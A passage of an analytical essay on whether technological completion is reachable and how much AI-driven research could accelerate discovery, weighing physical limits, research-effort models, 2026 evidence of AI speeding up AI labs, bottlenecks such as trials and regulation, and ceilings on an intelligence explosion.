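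Chaos is a different obstacle. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting a month ahead requires initial errors about 33,000 times smaller, and forecasting a year ahead requires errors about 10^55 times smaller. Quantum uncertainty alone would prevent that precision. Forecasting whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year is therefore probably impossible.

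A system that nobody can predict for long may still be easy to steer, because small pushes grow as fast as small errors do. In the 1980s, NASA engineers redirected an old solar observatory, ISEE-3, to a comet using small engine burns and five flybys of the Moon. Likewise, people who can't forecast next year's weather may still be able to get what they wanted the forecast for, by heating their houses and irrigating their fields.

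### Experiments out of reach

Some knowledge might require experiments that nobody can perform. Physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become inseparable at about the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10^28 electronvolts per particle. A car's full tank of petrol contains about that much energy, but an experiment would have to put it all into one collision. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 1.36 × 10^13 electronvolts, about a thousand trillion times less. With the same magnets, a ring that reached the Planck energy would have a circumference of about 2,600 light years, and the protons would radiate away their energy long before they completed a lap.

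No known technology depends on what happens at Planck-scale energies. Physics at ordinary energies depends little on the details of physics at much higher ones, so engineers could build nuclear reactors two decades before anyone proposed quarks. A machine that exploited Planck-scale effects would usually have to produce Planck-scale energies itself, so the same obstacle that prevents us from studying those effects might also prevent us from building the machine.

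Some exceptions are conceivable. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently argued that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, could make protons decay without being used up. Anyone with a supply of monopoles could then get over a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of matter as hydrogen fusion releases. In the theories that predict this, monopoles are around a trillion times too heavy for the Large Hadron Collider to make. People might still find some left over from the Big Bang, but searches so far have found none. If monopoles exist and nobody can ever make or catch one, this way of getting energy would be possible but unreachable. It would be an exception to the conjecture only if nothing else could provide the same capability.

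### How long is "indefinitely"?

How most of these limits affect Bostrom's conjecture depends on how much time and material an "indefinitely prolonged" effort gets, which he doesn't specify. If both are unlimited, people could write out every possible design in order of length and test them all. Some tests might never finish, so they would work on the first design for an hour, then on the first two for an hour each, then on the first three, and so on. They would eventually find any device that has a finite description and passes its test in a finite time, and they would also find the 512-bit key.

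Even this search fails if nobody can recognise the answer. Claude Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secure if the sender combines it with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. Trying every key produces every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent. If the sender and the recipient destroy their copies of the key, a device that prints the message is still physically possible, but no search will identify it. This doesn't refute the conjecture, but only because reading one lost message is not an important basic capability.

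Blind search achieves very little, even with the resources of the observable universe. The 10^120 operations available, or about 2^399, could test every design up to about 400 bits long, which is 50 characters of text. To find longer designs, people need clues that narrow the search.

A thing can be easy to make and still impossible for anyone else to find. The owner of a 512-bit key made it with the equivalent of 512 coin tosses and may carry it on a key ring, but guessing it would take anyone else more than 10^120 operations. The conjecture therefore can't be saved by defining whatever takes more than 10^120 operations to find as physically impossible. Someone could infer that definition from *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, which argues that Lloyd's limits should count as constraints on physics as a whole.

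| Limit | With unlimited resources | With the observable universe's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Huge search, with clues | Delays discovery | Delays discovery |
| Huge search, no clues, but a clear test | Delays discovery | Refutes the conjecture, if the capability is important |
| No way to recognise the answer | Refutes it, if the capability is important | The same |
| No general test (the halting problem) | Only the general test is ruled out | The same |
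| An experiment too large to perform | Delays discovery, if a large enough machine is possible | Refutes it, if the capability is important and has no other route |

No known example meets the conditions for refuting the conjecture, and nobody has shown that there can't be one. The conjecture is easier to defend if it covers only capabilities that people could recognise once they had them and could approach through partial successes or theory. Bostrom's wording has no such restriction, so a single important capability as hard to find as a 512-bit key would make the conjecture false in a finite universe.

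## How much would AI speed up discovery?

Many obstacles to discovery only cause delay, and the length of the delay depends on how much research people do. The number of researchers grows by at most about 4% a year, partly because each new one takes decades to raise and train. But once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If AI systems could do the thinking that researchers do, total research effort could grow much faster than it ever has, even if no single system were cleverer than a good scientist.

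### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated how fast progress would then be, starting from the trends of early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these gave more than a tenfold gain each year. Developers can use such a gain to lower running costs instead of raising ability, and costs had been falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The stock of chips for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability could grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

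This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research, but that share rises quickly. Suppose there are about ten million human researchers and AI systems do the work of another 100,000. At this growth rate, the AI systems would do the work of 2.5 million people a year later and 62 million the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their calculation at parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

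They then asked how much total effort would have to rise to fit a century of ordinary progress into a decade. In the idea production function, they set λ, the stepping-on-toes exponent, to ¾ and β, the fishing-out exponent, to 2.4. Because researchers get in one another's way, making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the model, effort has to grow 4% a year to sustain the usual pace of progress, so it has to grow 40% a year to sustain ten times that pace. Over ten years, that multiplies the effort needed by another 1.4^10, or about 29. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620, hence their figure of at least 600.

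That is a little low, because a century of growth at 4% a year multiplies research effort by about 50, and fitting the same progress into a decade requires the same increase. The product is then about 1,100. This correction is small compared with the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger, but algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the capacity of the chips that run the models doubles every year. Research effort therefore still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold (10^7) in a decade, and they conclude that the decade would bring more than 300 years of progress.

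### Changing the assumptions

The conservative case is easy to recompute. With effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which is the model's ordinary pace. Let A be the level of technology and S the research effort, both equal to 1 at the start. Solving the idea production function for changing effort gives

A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × ∫ S^0.75 dt.

If S grows fivefold a year, the integral over ten years is about 145,000. The right-hand side is then about 4,340, and A is about 33. At 1.25% a year, ordinary progress would take about 280 years to reach that level. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a roughly 50-fold rise, which is close to the result of calculating in yearly steps instead of continuously.

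The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Conservative case: effort grows fivefold a year | 280 |
| Effort grows 25-fold a year | 660 |
| Effort only doubles each year | 80 |
| More crowding (λ = ½) | 220 |
| Severe crowding (λ = ¼) | 90 |
| Laboratories and equipment don't grow | 170 |
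| Progress depends on the logarithm of effort | 70 |

The table omits the fishing-out exponent β because changing it doesn't affect the answer. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, AI achieves less in its decade, but people would also have achieved less in an ordinary century.

For the row about laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research inputs are 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, roughly as in American research budgets. They also assume that more of one can always make up for less of the other. The last row drops the second assumption. In that scenario, AI systems first do all the work they can do in parallel, and after that extra researchers mostly wait for results. The growth rate then rises only 13-fold by the end of the decade and averages about seven times its ordinary level, even without any fishing-out effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede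 in a note that under this scenario the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

The exponents are also less certain than the arithmetic. Economists estimated them from a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold. Nobody has observed a ten-million-fold rise, and a formula that fits the smaller increase could easily fail for the larger one.

### AI research results in 2026

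The most striking evidence that AI can do research comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, was proved with AI. On 2 December Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. In the same few months, AI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4.

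Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so the results can't have come just from doing routine work faster. But we can't calculate the speed-up from them, because nobody knows when people would have found the proofs on their own. Companies also have more reason to announce their models' successes than their failures.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets an open-ended problem, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. The model describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The first model then chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and compared each model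 with the best expert attempt at each task. If a model reaches a score in 20 hours that the expert needs 40 hours to reach, the model is twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, although with only eight tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then. The quality of their final results, however, kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in the quality of the best result they can reach.

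Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the solutions by how original they were. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, a few modified a part, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained no new parts either. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention. The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

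In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found similar weaknesses. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. AI models also seem weak at deciding which problems deserve attention, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

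The same models can thus settle famous problems and produce mediocre reports. One likely reason is that reports, unlike proofs, can't be judged simply right or wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn's results fit this explanation. In four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method from two models, which had to work out what counted as progress. Efficiency fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

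### Is AI already speeding up a laboratory?

The best evidence about a whole research organisation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

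Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that for AI to double the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power, which AI research assistants don't provide. For overall progress to double, progress from better methods has to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays the same, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by between 2² and 3², or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that AI currently speeds up labour about ten times.

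Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees surprisingly well with this. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In July, METR (2026) noted earlier self-reported speed-ups of about four times at Anthropic and about two times in METR's own survey, and both original reports came with strong cautions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the supply of experiments probably didn't stay the same, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With fixed computing, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, and tripling the computing as well raises that to 5.8. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration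 once the extra computing is counted. One could reply that the chips were worth buying only because AI supplied the ideas. Either way, if AI researchers run short of experiments, progress won't rise in proportion to their number.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the same evidence counts against economists who expected a shortage of experiments to prevent almost any speed-up from extra labour, since a doubling has apparently happened without reaching that limit. Davidson adds that the limit could still come later, and always found that version of the objection more plausible.

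Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

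AI may not have caused the bend in the curve, though. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. The company's president described the model released near the bend as two years of research producing results all at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from a backlog of ordinary human research, and the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up that backlog. A few more models would help show which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already reported in April strong evidence of acceleration in three of the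 four broader measures it examined, driven by models that reason at length before they answer.

All of this concerns AI research, where nearly every experiment runs on a computer. If making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress there, it should help less in fields whose experiments involve mice or molten steel.

### Work that AI can't hurry

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five things that would hold back a very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

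A small example shows how much the first item on his list matters. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend nine thinking, programming and analysing data, and one waiting for mice to grow old. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years, so the overall gain is 5.3-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 years and the gain is 9.2-fold. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project still takes a year, and the gain never exceeds tenfold. In general, if a share f of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes s times as fast, the gain is

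1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

which can never be more than 1/f. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. When half the work can't be hurried, the limit is twofold. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning about Anthropic's programmers. If work other than coding used to take half their time and they can't do without it, faster coding can at most double what they produce.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main formula has no such ceiling, which is why its results are so large. Making a century of progress in a decade means going ten times faster. If 10% of the work on every line of research could not be sped up, even unlimited AI could only just reach that pace.

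The ceiling applies to a chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, but many chains can run at once. Twenty experiments of five years each take a century if each depends on the last, but only five years if they are independent and run at the same time. How much AI can speed up a field therefore depends on how long its chains are. That is hard to know in advance, because researchers often can't tell what the next experiment should be until they see the result of the last.

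AI could also shorten the chains. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and researchers could use old data to answer new questions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But these are predictions, and AlphaFold learned to make them from decades of laboratory measurements. Simulations can replace experiments only where people already understand the system well enough to simulate it or have plenty of data to learn from.

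Human trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within two days. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. The design took less than 1% of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days.

The same vaccine also shows how much of the usual delay people can remove. New vaccines had typically taken around ten years. Moderna took eleven months because governments paid for factories before anyone knew the vaccine worked, the stages of testing overlapped, and so many people were catching covid that the trial could soon show whether the vaccine worked. Better drug candidates would also help, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised that to five in ten, the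 same trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if no trial finished sooner. Amodei argues that many trials have to be long and large because the drugs in them barely work. A drug with a big effect can be tested in less time and with fewer patients.

Some questions would take years to answer even with AI. A company that claims its drug adds twenty years to a healthy person's life can measure signs of ageing in the blood after six months, but someone has to establish that those signs predict survival, which requires following people until enough of them have died.

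Regulation also adds delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A legislature could shorten that notice period, but more research could not. Countries that relaxed their rules would get the benefits first, which would give others a reason to follow, although many people would think some of the rules worth the wait.

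MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that even if medicine stood still, fast enough progress in mathematics, computing and computer-heavy biology could bring the average across fields to a century's worth of progress. This argument is weaker than it seems because a very productive industry often shrinks as a share of the economy. American farmers now grow far more than they did in 1900 but account for less than 1% of national income. If computing's share shrank in the same way, slower industries would count for more in the average. The reply also doesn't support the Technological Completion Conjecture, which requires every important capability to arrive, including the slowest.

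### Why mathematics comes first

Mathematics has almost none of these bottlenecks. A mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Checking is quick too. OpenAI's models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and a version that a computer could check, written in the language Lean, was ready the next day. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the bad ones without waiting for anything outside the computer. Reliable checks also help train models, because developers can reward each correct proof without asking an expert to read it.

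Medicine is nearly the opposite of mathematics, because treatments have to be tested on people, who respond slowly, differ from one another, and have a right not to take part. Other fields fall somewhere in between. Software resembles mathematics, except that users have to say whether they like the result. Chemists can often run a reaction in an afternoon, while particle physicists may wait twenty years for a new machine. If AI speeds up research, the gap between what people know in theory and what they have tested will probably widen, as the fast fields produce ideas faster than the slow ones can test them.

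### Machines that build machines

More laboratories would solve part of the problem, and AI might help build them. Today a factory owner who buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots could do the work, including making more robots, the number of machines could keep doubling until materials, energy or land ran short. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this rapid, sustained growth an "industrial explosion".

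AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since a person can do that remotely too. The robots would still need good hands and would have to be cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect costs to fall as production rises. Solar panel prices have dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total number built. If robots followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold increase in the number ever built (about 16.6 doublings) would multiply the price by 0.8^16.6, reducing it from $100,000 to about $2,500.

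Even a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months. Because it can work around the clock, MacAskill and Moorhouse value it at five workers on $50,000 a year, so it would earn $225,000 a year after $25,000 for power and upkeep. This holds only if the robot is as capable as a human worker and there are plenty of unfilled jobs at today's wages, and those jobs would run out once there were millions of robots. A factory also takes longer to reproduce than a robot. If an automated factory can build another in two years and three quarters of the factories do so, their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half.

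The physicist Damon Binder tried a different method, which he explained in an interview with Forethought. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He estimated that it would double roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

Production today is far from that scale. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. By its estimates, production of humanoids is doubling every six months, from almost nothing, and production of arms every eight years. When demand for a product suddenly jumped, as in the Second World War or with drones after the invasion of Ukraine, production in the most comparable cases grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Those increases relied on human managers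 and workers, so they may be a poor guide to factories that AI runs. But people would have to build the first automated factories, and until those are built, something like the historical pace seems more likely.

If physical inputs doubled every year from the start of the decade, the table's figure of 170 years with fixed laboratories would rise to about 220. After ten years there would be a thousand times as many laboratories, each with robots working around the clock. They could run a thousand times as many experiments at once, but each experiment would still take as long, and robots could not supply volunteers for human trials. An industrial explosion would therefore help most in fields that lack equipment and least in those where experiments depend on waiting for something to grow, decay or die.

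### When would it start?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation covers only the period after parity, which they thought in 2025 would probably come within two decades. Forecasters disagree widely about the timing.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published some of the earliest dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's unanimous view is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn used their three-month doubling time in an earlier version of the AI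 Futures Project's model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that skill at small, easily scored tasks grows at the same rate as skill at real work.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on inevitability, expects a longer wait. In a debate in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was even more cautious in predicting when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, said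 2047.

These forecasts are about different events. AI could replace AI researchers well before it could replace lawyers and accountants, so the AI Futures Project and the panel could both be right. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs and the reports of acceleration at Anthropic, and some of its members might give earlier dates now. None of the dates is a forecast of when new technology will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between a jump in research effort and its results, and in medicine the lag could be much longer.

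## Would accelerating AI reach the end state or stop short of it?

Forecasts of when AI will outperform experts don't cover what the AI would then invent, but some writers have made predictions about that. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine better than people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology that people could then foresee, along with many that nobody had thought of. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra expects "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing things. Examples include spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light and machines that build products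 molecule by molecule.

Both forecasts differ from the Technological Completion Conjecture. Bostrom's 2003 claim is stronger on timing, since the conjecture has no deadline, but it doesn't require AI to find everything. A superintelligence could build whatever people foresaw in 2003, invent many things they didn't, and still never find some other important capability. Cotra's forecast is the easiest to test because it gives examples and a deadline, but a civilisation with very fast spacecraft might still be far from completion.

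### How hard are the technologies?

Epoch AI splits forecasts like Cotra's into two claims. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that once AI systems do all AI research, they will soon be far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these systems could build near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years, which is true only if a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle to such projects. Epoch AI objects that hardly anyone has checked this by estimating how much work a particular technology would take. Economic forecasts can't replace such estimates, because even if we knew that AI would multiply world output a hundredfold, we wouldn't know whether people could travel to other stars or copy their brains into computers.

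Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials, and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

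This is exploratory engineering that specifies the workforce. Researchers could then change the assumptions in the second step to see which ones matter. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

A rough calculation shows how much can depend on a figure like that. Suppose a solar power system starts at one gigawatt and doubles every four weeks. After about 27 doublings, or a little over two years, it would produce as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth. After about 58 doublings, or four and a half years, it would match the Sun's entire output, which would require a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the star. At that speed, Cotra's timescale doesn't look absurd. But the last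 31 doublings would have to happen in space, with different materials and machines. If each of those took a year, the whole project would take about 33 years.

Epoch AI argues that we can reason about what a superintelligence could do by starting with a weaker AI that we understand better, such as a billion systems that each match the top human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer systems could too. This answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but only if the weaker systems would succeed. If they would fail, cleverer systems might still succeed, although Epoch AI points out that we would at least know which abilities to argue about.

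### Why AI ability probably won't shoot up to infinity

If AI ability could grow without limit within a few years, estimating the difficulty of each technology might not matter much. The philosopher Toby Ord examines what such growth would require in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many models of AI improving AI use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the AI's ability and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a definite date. For example, if r is 2 and A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, then A = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after six months and 100 after 0.99 years, and it would be infinite after exactly one year.

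Economic models can produce this result even when ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do the research, making them more efficient has the same effect as hiring more researchers, so L in the idea production function rises in proportion to A. The function then contains A^λ × A^(1−β), so r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in rounds. Each system helps design its successor, which must be trained before it can start on the next one. The generation time is how long a round takes. Suppose each round adds A² to the AI's ability, A, which is equivalent to r = 2. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount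 and only finitely many rounds of a fixed length fit in before any given date.

Growth could reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed. Digital researchers running on the faster computers then achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

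The time each generation takes also has to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't happen in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the generations together take about 101 years. Ability would then become infinite even if each generation added only 1 to it.

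Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, producing a new stock of better chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. AI could shorten all of these, but each probably has some minimum. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a week. After four years, computers would be 256 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then double every week, growing extremely fast but remaining finite.

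Ord concludes that feedback of this kind by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Rising growth rates alone are therefore no sign that growth will become infinite. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as great after a year, but it would never become infinite.

A score can also become infinite while ability stays limited. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that stops making mistakes on some set of tasks has an infinite score, even if those tasks are all it can do. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

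### Where the growth would stop

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI, and its ability grows exponentially.
2. AI systems do more and more of the research. The generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. AI ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

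The plateau's height depends on which ceiling the AI hits first. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could not predict chaotic systems for long, and would lose a sufficiently unfair game. The next is resources. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the available training data set lower ceilings. The data leave out much of what people know but never write down. Finally, the AI that starts the process might have flaws that stop the process early. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the highest ceiling, and so treat the resulting AI as omniscient.

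Davidson and colleagues estimate how far away some of these ceilings are. They measure progress in effective computing power, which counts a better algorithm as extra chips. The table gives their estimates and the reasoning from a companion research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

| Improvement | Room left, in powers of ten | Reasoning |
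|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | A human-level AI might need 10^29 calculations to train, but a person learns in a lifetime with about 10^24. Better data and algorithms might beat the brain by another 4 to 10 powers of ten. |
| Chip technology | About 6 | Chips do about 10^13 calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, allows about 3 × 10^19. |
| Chip production, with energy from Earth | About 5 | AI chips could use 100 times their present share of electricity, and solar power could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. |
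| Solar power from space | About 9 more | Collectors could capture everything the Sun gives off. |

The total is about 23 powers of ten with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. At the recent growth rate of tenfold a year, reaching the first ceiling would take 23 years. Davidson and colleagues think effective computing power could conceivably double every day or so, which would reach the same ceiling in about 76 days.

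These increases in computing power may add less ability than their size suggests. In recent years, each improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has required about a thousand times as much effective computing power. If that continues, 23 powers of ten would bring nearly eight more such improvements, and 32 nearly eleven. Nobody has shown that eight would be enough to develop every important technology, or even the ones on Cotra's list. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 12 powers of ten for software are the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15 and cover only the efficiency of training. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could get around Landauer's limit.

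Progress could also stall long before it reaches these limits, and then resume. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI quickly improves its own software about a thousandfold, then slows down because further progress requires better chips and more factories, which take much longer. Ignoring obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% if AI improves only software, and about 90% if AI and robots also design and produce the chips. A first plateau might therefore last only until the factories are ready.

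Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, doubt that anyone can forecast where the limits lie. By their standard, a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They say that even this system would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, rearrange matter at will with tiny robots, or build a Dyson sphere.

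They list hard limits that would bind any AI, including the speed of light, the halting problem and the need to run some experiments in real time. But we can learn little from these limits about particular technologies. No computer could play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games to search, but chess programs still beat every human player. Even if a proof rules out a perfect version of some capability, an imperfect version may still do everything people want.

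Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible ceiling that Ord does not list, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI models learn mostly from human writing, so they may be able to combine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

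They may be right, but people also needed more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics to get from Newton to general relativity, and the imagined model has no telescope. This autumn, AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, a kind of result that specialists had thought almost out of reach. The proof is some evidence against a strict barrier, but people had posed the question and defined its terms. An AI that identified an important new question and invented the concepts needed to answer it would be better evidence.

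### AI could level off long before technology does

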